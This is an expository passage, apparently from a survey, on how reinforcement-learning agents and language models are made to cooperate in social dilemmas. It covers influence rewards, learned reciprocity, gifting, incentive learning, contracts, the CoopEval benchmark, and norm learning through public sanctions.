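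A matrix game makes this easier than a gridworld because the prompt can include both players' payoffs, so the model does not have to infer them. A harder test is whether a moral preference holds when acting on it lowers the model's own payoff. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) tested language models without such training in repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas and public goods games with an explicit moral context. The models often failed to act morally, particularly when doing so reduced their own payoff. Prompting alone was therefore not enough for those models, and fine-tuning has not yet been shown to work better in settings far from the games used in training.

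## Can agents cooperate without seeing each other's rewards?

Reward sharing and inequity aversion require agents to know each other's rewards. Other methods try to use only an agent's own reward and what it sees others do. Some reward an agent for changing its partners' behaviour, while others make it cooperate only as long as its partners do. Several of these methods still use more information during training.

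### Rewarding influence

In Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an agent earns an extra reward when its action changes what another agent does. After acting, agent $k$ estimates how agent $j$ would have behaved if $k$ had acted differently. It averages $j$'s action probabilities over everything $k$ might have done, and compares this average with $j$'s probabilities given what $k$ actually did:

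$$c^k = \sum_{j\neq k} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\,p(a^j \mid a^k, o^j)\,\big\|\,p(a^j \mid o^j)\,\right]$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are the same. The agent maximises $\alpha e^k + \beta c^k$, where $e^k$ is its extrinsic reward and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights.

For example, suppose $k$ is equally likely to walk or stand still, and $j$ heads for the orchard with probability 0.9 if $k$ walks and 0.1 if it stands still. On average, $j$ heads for the orchard with probability 0.5, and either action earns $k$ an influence reward of about 0.37. If $j$ ignores $k$, the reward is zero. If $k$ walks 90 per cent of the time, its average influence reward drops to about 0.15, because $j$'s response to walking is now close to its average behaviour. Agent $k$ therefore gains by varying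 its behaviour in ways that others respond to.

The formula doesn't include $j$'s reward. Agent $k$ would earn the same 0.37 by firing a beam half the time if $j$ usually fled when $k$ fired and stayed when $k$ didn't. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that influence can be non-cooperative, and that the outcome may depend on the game and the weight given to influence.

The experiments used groups of five agents, trained in three ways. In the basic version, an influencer reads the other agents' policies directly and moves before they do. In the second version, agents send each other symbols, and the influence reward trains only the choice of symbol. In the third, each agent learns to predict the others' next actions and uses those predictions to estimate its influence. The table gives the group's total reward at the end of training.

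| Agents | Clean Up | Commons Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity-averse, from earlier work | 275 | 750 |
| Basic influence | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence with learned predictions | 392 | 588 |

Every version beat selfish agents in both games, but none beat inequity aversion in both. The version with learned predictions is the most realistic because it needs no access to anyone's policy, but it beat selfish agents only modestly in Commons Harvest. The scores come from the best settings found for each method. For Commons Harvest, Jaques and colleagues left out runs in which one agent never learned to pick apples, because one fewer harvester raises the group's total.

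Influence seems to have helped because it made agents' actions informative to others. In one Clean Up run, the only influencer moved only when it was going after an apple. Its movements showed the other agents whether there were apples outside their view, so an agent at the river could tell whether its cleaning had worked.

The messages had a similar effect. The listener learns its movements only from its own extrinsic reward, so it has no reason to respond to a message that doesn't help it. Across 100 combinations of settings and random seeds, agents influenced more by messages also earned more, with a correlation of 0.67 in Clean Up and 0.34 in Commons Harvest. This safeguard against misleading messages depends on repeated play, in which a sender that misleads others loses its influence. It also doesn't apply to the version with learned predictions, where the influence reward trains the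 agent's movements directly.

Better information helps agents divide up the work, but it doesn't remove the temptation to free ride. The influence reward is also the same whether or not a partner cooperates. Jaques and colleagues didn't test their agents against trained defectors, so it is unknown how easily a defector could exploit them. Even in the version with learned predictions, agents receive everyone's latest actions, including those of agents outside their view.

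### Tit-for-tat with learned policies

Reciprocity deals with free riding more directly. Its best-known form, tit-for-tat, comes from game theory and copies the partner's last move. It won tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who attributed its success to four properties: it starts by cooperating, is easy to understand, retaliates and forgives. A gridworld has no single move to copy, so an agent has to learn what cooperation and defection look like and then judge which its partner is doing.

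Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, first train two pairs of policies. One pair learns from the sum of both players' rewards and becomes cooperative, while the other learns from each player's own reward and becomes selfish. The agent then plays as follows:

1. It starts with the cooperative policy.
2. If its partner's action differs from the one the cooperative policy would choose, it simulates the game from both actions, with both players cooperating afterwards. The difference in the partner's average reward is the partner's gain from deviating.
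3. It adds up these gains. Once the total passes a threshold, it switches to the selfish policy for long enough that the partner loses more than it gained.
4. It goes back to cooperating.

Suppose the partner has gained 1 by taking a coin it should have left, and loses 0.1 per step while the agent is selfish. If the designer wants the loss to be at least twice the gain, the punishment has to last at least 20 steps.

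Lerer and Peysakhovich tested this in Coins, where an agent that takes a coin of its partner's colour gains 1 point and the partner loses 2. "Grim" in the table is an agent that switches permanently to the selfish policy the first time its partner departs from the cooperative one.

| Policy | Reward with a copy of itself | Reward against a defector, relative to defecting | Partner's gain from cooperating instead of defecting |
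|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Always defect | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Learned tit-for-tat | 63 | −16 | 33 |
| Grim | 2 | 0 | −59 |

Learned tit-for-tat was the only policy that rewarded its partner more for cooperating than for defecting. A defector can still exploit it, though much less than it can exploit an unconditional cooperator. The defector gets another chance each time the policy returns to cooperating, so Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest making the punishment harsher each time. Grim did badly even with a copy of itself because it compares actions, so it can mistake a cooperative partner's different route to the same coin for defection. Measuring the partner's gain avoids this mistake. The results were similar in a version of the video game Pong in which scoring a point takes two from the opponent.

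The method also comes close to steering how others learn. When Lerer and Peysakhovich trained a new selfish agent in Coins with an unconditional cooperator as its partner, it learned to exploit the cooperator. With learned tit-for-tat as its partner, it learned to cooperate, and both earned more. Unlike opponent shaping, the method does not model the partner's learning. It makes defection unprofitable, which an ordinary learner discovers by trial and error.

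The agent has to know how the game rewards its partner, both to train the cooperative policy and to simulate the partner's gains, but it doesn't have to see those rewards during a match. It also needs an accurate simulator, and Lerer and Peysakhovich tested the agent only with two players. In larger groups there may be many equally good cooperative policies. In Clean Up, for example, an agent eating apples may be doing its part or free riding.

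### Matching a partner's niceness

Cooperation also comes in degrees, which is hard to match by switching between two policies. Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, instead train "imitators" to be as cooperative as a selfish agent that they call the innovator. The imitator learns two estimates of its own future return. $V(s)$ is based on the innovator's situation $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ also takes into account the innovator's action $a$. The niceness of the action is the difference:

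$$n(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

An action is nice if it raises the imitator's expected return. The imitator keeps a running total of the innovator's niceness, $N_{\text{inv}}$, that decays over time, and uses the same network to compute a total for its own behaviour, $N_{\text{im}}$. Its intrinsic reward is $-(N_{\text{im}} - N_{\text{inv}})^2$. The imitator therefore loses reward for being less nice than the innovator and also for being nicer, and the second penalty makes it retaliate.

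In Coins, the network gave an average niceness of −0.35 to taking the other player's coin and about zero to everything else. If the innovator has just taken one of the imitator's coins and the imitator has taken none of the innovator's, the imitator's penalty at that step is about 0.12 before scaling. The imitator can reduce the penalty by taking a coin in return or by waiting for the memory to fade.

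In Clean Up, a group of one innovator and four imitators earned far more than five selfish agents did. In a typical episode, the innovator cleaned the river from time to time, which led several imitators to join it. The innovator still maximised only its own reward. In Commons Harvest, the group first learned to strip the apples and later learned to harvest more sustainably. Eccles and colleagues also put several copies of the trained Clean Up innovator together without imitators. As the copies continued learning, they soon went back to free riding.

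The imitator never sees another agent's reward, so this method comes closer to solving the original problem than learned tit-for-tat does. But the imitator must see the innovator's situation and actions, and the two must have the same actions, observations and payoffs, because the imitator evaluates itself with a network trained on the innovator. Eccles and colleagues had to swap the coin colours in the innovator's view to make this work in Coins.

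Eccles and colleagues also tried replacing the learned measure with a hand-written one, such as counting how often an agent removes waste. This worked better in Commons Harvest and slightly better in Clean Up. To check that imitators were responding to the innovator, they trained another network to predict everyone's actions and measured how strongly it linked each pair of agents. In Clean Up, the link from innovator to imitator was 0.97 with the hand-written measure but only 0.35 with the learned one, compared with 0.27 between selfish agents, so the learned reciprocity seems fairly weak. In Coins, neither version matched the near-perfect cooperation of learned tit-for-tat, which they attribute to tit-for-tat's clearer response to defection.

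Imitators should limit their losses to a defector, since they become less nice when their partner does, but Eccles and colleagues didn't test them against a partner committed to defecting. The five-player results also depend on the designer choosing one agent for all the others to follow. If two innovators behaved differently, the imitators would have to decide whose behaviour to match, and in Clean Up they can't stop cleaning in response to one agent without also hurting the rest.

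### Reciprocal Q-Augmentation

*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) returns to two-player games, where it is clear who defected and whom to punish. Each agent estimates its partner's reward by working out what reward it would receive in the partner's place.

The agent first learns to predict how its partner will respond to each action it might take, using a network that summarises the partner's recent behaviour. Game theorists call such a prediction a conjecture. The agent also learns $Q_i(s,a_i,a_j)$, its own expected return when it takes action $a_i$ and its partner takes $a_j$. It then adds a second term in which the two players have changed places:

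$$Q_i^C = Q_i(s,a_i,a_j) + \alpha\, Q_i(s,\hat a_j,a_i)$$

Here $\hat a_j$ is the predicted response and $\alpha$ is the weight on the partner's estimated return. Changing the plus sign to a minus gives $Q_i^D$, which favours actions that hurt the partner. The agent trains a cooperative policy on the version with the plus sign and a defecting policy on $Q_i^D$.

A single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma shows how this works. It uses Morri and colleagues' payoffs, with $\alpha = 1$ and a correct prediction of the partner's move.

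| Own move, partner's move | Own payoff | Estimate of partner's payoff | Cooperative value | Defecting value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0 | 4 | 4 | −4 |
| Defect, cooperate | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Defect, defect | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The cooperative value favours cooperation whatever the partner does, just as equal reward sharing would, and the defecting value always favours defection. The estimate is exact here because the game is symmetrical. The method also worked in matrix games where the players had different payoffs in the same order of preference, but it could badly misjudge a partner with different preferences.

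The agent decides when to switch between cooperating and defecting using a rule that Morri and colleagues adapted from Lerer and Peysakhovich. At each step, the agent estimates how much reward it loses because its partner didn't take the action that the agent's own cooperative policy would have chosen in the partner's place. It adds this estimate to a running total that can't fall below zero. When the total passes a threshold, the agent defects for a fixed number of steps, resets the total and cooperates again. The rule needs only the agent's own reward, because it tracks the agent's losses instead of the partner's gains, which learned tit-for-tat uses.

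The switching matters because the cooperative policy alone is easy to exploit. Against a selfish learner trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, it earned 0.7 per round of the Prisoner's Dilemma while the learner earned 3.7. Two defectors would have earned 1 each. With switching, the PPO learner began to cooperate. The table gives the two players' combined reward in three repeated games. In the Traveller's Dilemma, each player names a number from 2 to 10, and both receive the lower number. The player who named it then gets 2 more, and the other gets 2 less.

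| Game | Best possible | Two PPO learners | Pre-trained switching agent with PPO | Switching agent learning alongside PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 6 | 2 | 5.99 | 5.99 |
| Stag Hunt | 8 | 4 | 8.00 | 7.98 |
| Traveller's Dilemma | 20 | 14 | 19.3 | 16.8 |

This again influences what the partner learns without modelling its learning rule. A PPO learner can adapt to punishment, but Morri and colleagues didn't test the switching agent against a partner that keeps defecting even when punished. Such a partner could exploit the agent each time it resumed cooperating.

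The evidence for switching was weaker in CleanUp-Lite, a two-player version of Clean Up on a 4-by-5 grid. Two PPO learners earned a combined reward of 14, compared with 16 for a PPO learner and the switching agent, and 18 for a PPO learner and the purely cooperative agent. These differences were small relative to the spread between runs. The switching agent also tried to zap its partner about twice as often as the cooperative agent did. Morri and colleagues conclude that retaliation helps less when the main difficulty is dividing up the work.

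The agent sees the full state of the game and both players' actions. Morri and colleagues say it needs no access to its partner's policy, but their training formula averages over that policy, so it is unclear whether the method can work entirely without that access.

### The status-quo loss

Badjatiya, Sarkar and colleagues (2020), in *Inducing Cooperative behaviour in Sequential-Social dilemmas through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, have each agent also learn from imagined play in which both players repeat their last moves for up to ten rounds. If $r_{t-1}$ is the last reward, $R_t$ the return that follows and $\kappa$ the number of repeats, the imagined return is

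$$\hat R_t = \frac{1-\gamma^{\kappa}}{1-\gamma}\, r_{t-1} + \gamma^{\kappa} R_t$$

With $\gamma = 0.96$ and ten repeats, the last reward counts about 8.4 times. A player just exploited for a payoff of −3 therefore sees a loss of about 25 and soon stops cooperating. Exploitation becomes rare, so the agents mostly compare mutual cooperation with mutual defection and learn to prefer cooperation. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, pairs trained this way reached almost full cooperation.

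In Coins, an agent trained with this loss learned to defect against a partner that always defected, so it is hard to exploit. It also defected against a partner that always cooperated, which a reciprocating agent would not do. Badjatiya and colleagues tested only two-player games. In the matrix games, an agent needs only its own reward and both players' last moves. In Coins, it must first work out which behaviour counts as cooperative, using a network trained to predict both players' rewards.

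## Can agents pay or bind one another to cooperate?

A payment can target a single agent, unlike a refusal to clean the river, so several methods let agents give each other reward or agree in advance who will pay whom. In principle, a selfish agent has reason to pay if it expects the resulting change in its partner's behaviour to be worth more than the payment.

### Gifting

Lupu and Precup (2020), in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, added one action to the commons game of Perolat and colleagues. Besides the time-out beam, each of ten agents had a gifting beam, which split a reward of 1 equally among the agents in range. Lupu and Precup compared three rules for who bears the cost:

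- Zero-sum: the giver loses as much as it gives.
- Fixed budget: each agent can give away 40 per episode at no cost to itself.
- Replenishable budget: an agent can give away 1 for every 2 apples it has picked, again at no cost.

Under both budget rules, the harvest collapsed between about episodes 1,500 and 3,500, as it did without gifting. With zero-sum gifts, it dipped only briefly, and the agents reached their best results nearly 2,000 episodes earlier. All the groups ended at about the same level.

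Much of the benefit of zero-sum gifts came from agents learning to shoot each other, rather than from agents rewarding each other for leaving apples alone. Early in training, agents pick many actions at random, including gifts. A zero-sum gift reduces the giver's reward by 1, but only if another agent is in range, so agents learned to avoid the loss by shooting whoever stood in front of them. When overharvesting began, they could already shoot well enough to quickly reduce the number of harvesters. Lupu and Precup also tested the agents with both beams switched off. The zero-sum agents harvested with more restraint than the others for a while, which suggests that gifts had some direct effect, but they too became greedy.

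By the end of training, the agents had almost stopped giving, because each one did better by keeping its reward and accepting gifts from others. The agents also couldn't tell each other apart, so they couldn't withhold gifts from those that never gave back.

Gifts are more promising when agents need help only at the start. *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021) reports that in the Stag Hunt, agents give to each other early in training, which makes hunting stag less risky, and they learn to hunt together. Hunting together is then stable without further gifts. In the commons, agents are still tempted to overharvest when the gifts stop.

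### Learning what to pay for

Gifting is hard to learn because the benefit arrives late. A payment changes the recipient's behaviour only after the recipient has learned from it, often many episodes later, while ordinary reinforcement learning links actions to rewards within an episode. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, therefore gave each agent a second neural network, separate from its policy, that decides how much to pay the others. Their method, Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), repeats four steps:

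1. The agents play an episode. Each agent's incentive network looks at its own observation and the other agents' actions, and sets a payment for each of them.
2. Each recipient $j$ updates its policy parameters from $\theta^j$ to $\hat\theta^j$, using its task reward plus the payments.
3. The agents play another episode with the updated policies.
4. Each giver $i$ works out how a change in its incentive parameters $\eta^i$ would have affected its own task return $J^i$ in the new episode, and adjusts them to increase that return minus a cost for the payments.

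The fourth step uses the chain rule:

$$\nabla_{\eta^i} J^i = \sum_{j\neq i}\left(\nabla_{\eta^i}\hat\theta^j\right)^{\top}\nabla_{\hat\theta^j}J^i$$

The first factor measures how the payments changed recipient $j$'s policy, and the second measures how that change affected the giver's return. Yang and colleagues classify LIO as opponent shaping because the giver differentiates through the recipient's learning step. It is a borderline case because the giver shapes the recipient only through payments. A LOLA agent has to change its own behaviour to influence its partner, whereas a LIO agent's policy learns in the ordinary way. LIO also measures the effect of a learning step that has already happened, while LOLA predicts the next one.

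In a game called Escape Room, one of two agents must pull a lever, taking a penalty of 1, so that the other can leave through a door and receive a reward of 10. Pairs of LIO agents came close to the best possible combined reward of 9. Ordinary learners with an added gifting action sometimes solved the game, but their results varied widely between runs.

Yang and colleagues also tested two-player Clean Up on two small maps. One LIO agent specialised in cleaning, while the other picked almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Their combined task reward approached that of a centrally trained pair and was well above that of inequity-averse agents. Ordinary learners with a gifting action also learned to clean, but then competed for the apples. Like the earlier two-player results, these provide little evidence about larger groups.

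The payments could also be large, up to 2 per step, which is twice the value of an apple. Yang and colleagues chose this limit so that payments could outweigh whatever an agent loses by cooperating. LIO payments are not true transfers, because they are deducted only when training the incentive network and not from the reward that trains the giver's policy.

When one LIO agent played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with an ordinary learner, the LIO agent rewarded its partner for cooperating but defected itself. Their combined task reward was about −3 per round, compared with −2 for mutual cooperation and −4 for mutual defection. An agent can thus exploit a partner by rewarding it for cooperating, and a LIO agent cannot refuse such a reward.

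### Tokens, and rewards that change

A simpler approach fixes the size of the payment in advance. In mutual acknowledgment token exchange (MATE), agents send each other tokens worth $x$ in reward. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, summarise its effect on a Prisoner's Dilemma. Two cooperators each gain $2x$, while a defector loses $x$ to the cooperator it exploits. Cooperation is then the best reply to a cooperator if $R+2x \ge T-x$, and to a defector if $S+x \ge P$, so the token has to satisfy

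$$x \ge \max\left\{P-S,\ \frac{T-R}{3}\right\}$$

With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 used earlier, a token of 1 is enough. If every payoff is ten times larger, the dilemma is the same but the token has to be worth at least 10. A designer who doesn't know the scale of the rewards, or can't stop it from drifting, can't choose $x$ reliably.

Altmann and colleagues replace the fixed token with a difference in rewards. In their method, DRIVE, an agent that is doing at least as well as it expected sends its latest reward $u_i$ to its neighbours. Each neighbour $j$ subtracts this from its own average reward for the current training period, $\bar u_j$, and sends back the difference $\Delta_{ij} = \bar u_j - u_i$. The agents then learn from

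$$u_i' = u_i + \min_j \Delta_{ij} - \min_j \Delta_{ji}$$

where a term is zero if nobody sent the corresponding message. Suppose a defector keeps getting 5 from a cooperator that gets 0, and only the defector sends its reward. The cooperator replies with −5, so the defector's reward falls to 0 and the cooperator's rises to 5. The two payoffs have changed places, and cooperating is now better whatever the partner does. If all payoffs grow tenfold, the correction grows with them.

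Altmann and colleagues compared DRIVE, MATE, LIO and inequity aversion in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in Coins with two and four players, and in a twelve-player commons game, with 20 runs each. With constant rewards, DRIVE and MATE cooperated most in the two larger games, with neither clearly ahead. They then made the rewards grow steadily, shrink, jump in steps or oscillate during training. DRIVE's cooperation barely changed, except for short dips when the oscillating rewards came close to zero. MATE kept cooperating only in the commons game with steadily growing rewards, and in some other cases it did worse than agents with no incentives. LIO kept cooperating in four-player Coins but cooperated much less in the other games.

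These changes applied equally to all agents. DRIVE compares raw rewards, so it could have the problem that Demir and colleagues found with inequity aversion, in which an agent that earns more per apple looks like an exploiter to its neighbours even if it harvests no more than they do.

### Contracts

Agents exchange gifts and tokens during play, but they agree on a formal contract before play begins. The contract sets out transfers of reward that depend on what happens in the game. *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022) adds a negotiation stage in which one agent proposes a contract and the others accept or refuse it. If they accept, no agent can break the contract.

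In the river example, each of five agents gains 2 apples by not cleaning. Suppose they agree that any agent that doesn't clean pays 3 apples, split equally among the other four. A lone free rider now gets $8-3=5$ apples, less than the 6 it would get by cleaning. If nobody else cleans, an agent that starts cleaning loses 2 apples but avoids a fine of 3. Cleaning is therefore better whatever the others do. If everyone cleans, nobody pays anything, whereas under the fixed reward sharing described earlier, agents in this game would still have to give away half of all their rewards.

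The paper proves that contracts make the best joint outcome stable if the set of possible contracts is rich enough and the agents can either see the full state of the game or detect when someone departs from the agreed behaviour. Under these conditions, every equilibrium in which no agent would want to change its plan at any stage achieves that outcome. This is because the agent proposing the contract can keep whatever the others don't need in order to accept, so it gains most from the contract with the largest total payoff.

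This also makes the result unfair. Without a contract, each agent in the river example gets 0, so the proposer could add a fee of 5 apples from each of the others, leaving them with 1 apple each and itself with 26. The total is still 30, but equality, as defined earlier, falls from 1 to 0.33. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a journal version with almost the same title, by Haupt, Christoffersen and Damani (2024), as its example of contracts that guarantee a high total but can divide it unequally.

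### CoopEval: four mechanisms on language models

Tewolde and colleagues tested whether language models make use of contracts and other arrangements that support cooperation. They used four one-shot dilemmas: the Prisoner's Dilemma, a small Traveller's Dilemma, a three-player public goods game, and a trust game in which one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns. They told each model to maximise its own points, and compared the plain games with four kinds of mechanism:

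- Repetition: the same players meet again with a probability of 80 per cent after each round, and see what happened in the last three rounds.
- Reputation: players change partners every round and see their new partner's recent history. A fuller version also shows the histories of that partner's earlier partners.
- Mediation: players can let a third party choose for them, following a plan that everyone can read beforehand.
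- Contracts: players can agree on payments that depend on their actions.

A good mediator for the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates on behalf of both players if both delegate to it. If only one delegates, it defects for that player. Delegating is therefore never worse than defecting, and it is better when the partner also delegates. The models had to design the mediators and contracts themselves. Each model proposed one, all of them voted, and each then decided whether to use the winning proposal.

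The six model set-ups were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Tewolde and colleagues played them against each other in every combination, three times each, and rescaled the scores so that 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. They also simulated a population in which higher-scoring models gradually replace lower-scoring ones.

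| Mechanism | Average score, all models equally common | Average score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, fuller history | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Reputation, partner's history only | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Theory alone wouldn't predict this ranking. Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, mediation, contracts and the fuller version of reputation can each support cooperation among selfish players. But universal defection also remains an equilibrium under these mechanisms, so the experiment shows which ones help models reach the cooperative equilibrium instead. The order of the top two, contracts and mediation, is less certain because their reported margins overlap and selection removes the difference between them.

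Much of mediation's lower score came from the weaker models. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate even when the winning mediator was good, and GPT-4o scored only 0.24 with mediation. Contracts were easier to use, because one good proposal often changed the payoffs enough to make cooperation the obvious choice. In the public goods game, 94 per cent of proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting whatever the others did. Contracts could also favour some players. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had simply cooperated, while Claude averaged 0.56.

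### Enforcement, observation and honest reports

One objection to all these methods is that somebody has to enforce the deal, see who broke it and keep honest accounts. The experiments mostly avoid this problem by having software transfer the gifts and carry out the contracts and mediators' plans exactly. Tewolde and colleagues add that players often can't transfer value at all, for example when an item is worth much more to its owner than to anyone else.

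Some experiments give agents less information about one another. In the basic version of LIO, each agent reads the other agents' policy parameters directly. In another version, agents estimate those parameters from behaviour. They also solved Escape Room, though more slowly, and still needed to know the others' observations and rewards. DRIVE requires less information, since agents in the commons game exchange messages only with those in view.

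However, DRIVE depends on agents reporting their rewards honestly. Altmann and colleagues argue that an agent gains no lasting advantage by staying silent, and that a defector still loses reward as long as one honest neighbour replies. They concede that false replies could penalise innocent agents and undermine cooperation. If everyone stops replying, the agents go back to being ordinary selfish learners. The argument about silence and lying is theoretical, and the main experiments use agents that follow the protocol.

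Repetition was the only CoopEval mechanism that did well without any binding commitment, since players only need to remember what their partners did. After selection, it scored almost as high as contracts. But it requires the same players to keep meeting. When the models changed partners every round, showing them each new partner's record worked much less well. They even cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record yet.

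## Can groups of agents sustain cooperation through norms, punishment and reputation?

Contracts and mediators work only if something outside the group carries them out. Many human groups cooperate without such help, because people punish those who break a shared rule or avoid those with a bad record. For learning agents to do the same, some must punish, and the others must be able to tell who deserves it.

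### Who pays for punishment

Suppose four agents in the river example clean and one free rides, and any agent can give up 3 apples to fine another agent 5. An agent gains only 2 apples by free riding, so the threat of a fine makes cleaning the better choice. When the free rider starts to clean, each of the other four gets 2 more apples. The punisher has given up 3 apples to gain 2, while the three cleaners that did not punish gain 2 each without giving up any. If one fine keeps the free rider cleaning for several rounds, the punisher recovers its 3 apples, but it would still have done better if another agent had issued the fine.

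Punishment is therefore itself a public good, and agents have a reason to leave it to others, which is known as the second-order free-rider problem. Fining agents that fail to punish creates the same problem again, because those fines also burden whoever imposes them. People have informal rules about how to enforce rules, called metanorms. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* describes metanorms as varying substantially between societies.

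Learning agents sometimes punish anyway because they gain something else from it. In the commons experiments described earlier, agents shot rivals to get more apples for themselves, and envious agents fined greedy ones to narrow the gap in rewards. Neither kind of agent was enforcing a shared rule, so the target may not learn what it did wrong. An agent shot while standing near an apple may only learn to keep its distance. Knowing what the punishment is for also seems to matter for people. *Punish and Voice*, which combined a laboratory public goods game with simulations, reports that punishment increases cooperation when it comes with a signal about the norm.

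### Learning what the group punishes

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) built agents that learn what their group punishes and then have a motive to punish the same things. Whenever one agent is close enough to zap another, a public record stores what the first agent saw and whether it zapped the other. Zapping counts as disapproval and not zapping counts as approval. All agents can learn from this record, but they don't see each other's rewards or policies.

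Each agent has its own classifier, a neural network that looks at an encounter and outputs a number $\Psi(o)$ between 0 and 1, which is higher for behaviour that the group tends to punish. The agent then receives an intrinsic reward that depends on whether its own punishments agree with the classifier:

$$\Omega(o,a) = \begin{cases} +\alpha & \text{if it zaps and } \Psi(o) \ge 0.5 \\ -\beta & \text{if it zaps and } \Psi(o) < 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{if it holds fire} \end{cases}$$

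In the main experiments $\beta$ was twice $\alpha$, so an agent lost twice as much by punishing behavior the group tolerated as it gained by punishing behavior the group disapproved of.

This can turn an accidental pattern into a rule. Suppose half of all encounters involve a grey agent and half a green one. Early in training, agents fire more or less at random, and happen to zap grey agents 6 per cent of the time and green ones 2 per cent. The classifier's training gives punished and unpunished encounters equal total weight, so an accurate classifier outputs more than 0.5 for any colour that agents zap more often than average. It would output about 0.61 for grey agents and 0.33 for green ones. Every agent now gains by zapping grey agents and loses by zapping green ones, so the initial difference grows.

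Vinitsky and colleagues tested this in two games where agents have to agree on how to cooperate as well as do their share of the work. In Allelopathic Harvest, sixteen agents plant and eat berries of three colours, and each colour grows faster the more of the field it covers. Half the agents get double reward from red berries and the other half from green. The second game is a version of Clean Up with two kinds of pollution. Apples grow faster the more unequal the amounts of the two kinds are, and if agents clean both equally, no apples grow. In both games, agents take on the colour of whatever they last planted or cleaned, and those that have been eating without working are grey. Agents can also zap each other. The first zap freezes the target for 25 steps, and a second one soon afterwards takes 10 points from it and removes it for another 25.

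The baseline groups used the same learning algorithm without the intrinsic reward. Over 20 runs of Allelopathic Harvest, groups with the reward ended up with one colour covering more than half the field on average. They also earned more in total than the baseline groups, even after subtracting the penalties for being zapped. Over 10 runs of Clean Up, they concentrated on one kind of pollution and again earned more. The gain must have come from how agents used zaps, not from zapping less, since the number of zaps was about the same in Allelopathic Harvest and higher in Clean Up. In Allelopathic Harvest, agents that free rode or planted the wrong colour became more likely to be zapped than those that planted the dominant one.

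Vinitsky and colleagues also changed parts of the method in the Clean Up game. When agents learned only from sanctions they had seen themselves, the group did better than the baseline but worse than with a public record. Making $\alpha$ and $\beta$ equal reduced the gain slightly. The method was much more sensitive to when the classifier stopped learning, which was after 50 million steps in the main experiments. When the classifier kept learning, the group's reward rose sharply early on and then fell. One possible reason is that once agents stop breaking a well-enforced rule, the classifier has no recent examples of the offence and forgets that the group punished it.

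The motive avoids the second-order free-rider problem by rewarding agents that punish. The designer supplies that reward, so the experiments don't show that selfish agents would enforce a norm when doing so leaves them worse off. The experiments also compare groups where every agent has the motive with groups where none does. In a mixed group, an agent without it could leave the punishing to the others.

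The method doesn't favour good norms over bad ones. In Allelopathic Harvest, no agent prefers blue berries to red or green, but if agents happen to plant blue early and punish free riders, the group can settle on blue, as happened in some runs. Vinitsky and colleagues accept that in other games their agents might learn only harmful or deeply unfair norms. They also note that enforcing any norm takes effort, which may not be worth it.

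A fixed classifier could cause problems when groups mix, because an agent raised in a group that plants red would still treat green planters as offenders after moving to a group that plants green. These experiments don't cover that case because the agents trained together, though some Melting Pot tests do place agents among others with a different convention. The norm also has to concern something visible in a single image, because the classifier receives only one at a time. The games make classification easier by colouring agents according to what they have just done.

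### Why a pointless rule can help

In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) fixed the norm in advance to study how agents learn to enforce and obey it. Eight agents at a time, drawn from a population of twelve, look for berries worth 4 points each. Pink berries are poisonous. A hundred steps after an agent eats one, the value of the berries it eats drops to 1 point. By then the agent has eaten many other berries, so it is hard to learn which one caused the drop.

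The researchers compared three versions of this world:

- With no rules, agents have to discover the poison for themselves.
- With the important rule, eating a pink berry is taboo. An agent that eats one changes colour in the eyes of the others, though it can't see its own mark.
- With the silly rule, eating one kind of harmless berry is also taboo and leaves the same mark.

An agent that is zapped loses 35 points. The punisher gains 15 points if the target was marked and loses 20 if it wasn't. Even a correct punishment therefore lowers the group's total by 20 points, and a mistaken one lowers it by 55. To benefit the group, a taboo has to prevent enough poisoning to make up for these losses.

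Without rules, agents never learned to avoid the poison. With either set of taboos they did, and the group earned more reward, even after accounting for the reward lost to punishment. The agents first stopped zapping unmarked agents, then got better at catching marked ones. They began to avoid the taboo berries only after that, since an agent has little reason to obey a rule that others enforce poorly.

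The silly rule speeds up the middle step because two taboo berries produce more offenders early on, which gives agents more practice at recognising, chasing and zapping them. This skill is the same for both taboos, but agents must learn to avoid each berry separately. Better punishment then teaches agents to avoid the poison sooner. Later in training, agents with two taboos ate fewer forbidden berries in total than agents with one, although their world contained twice as many.

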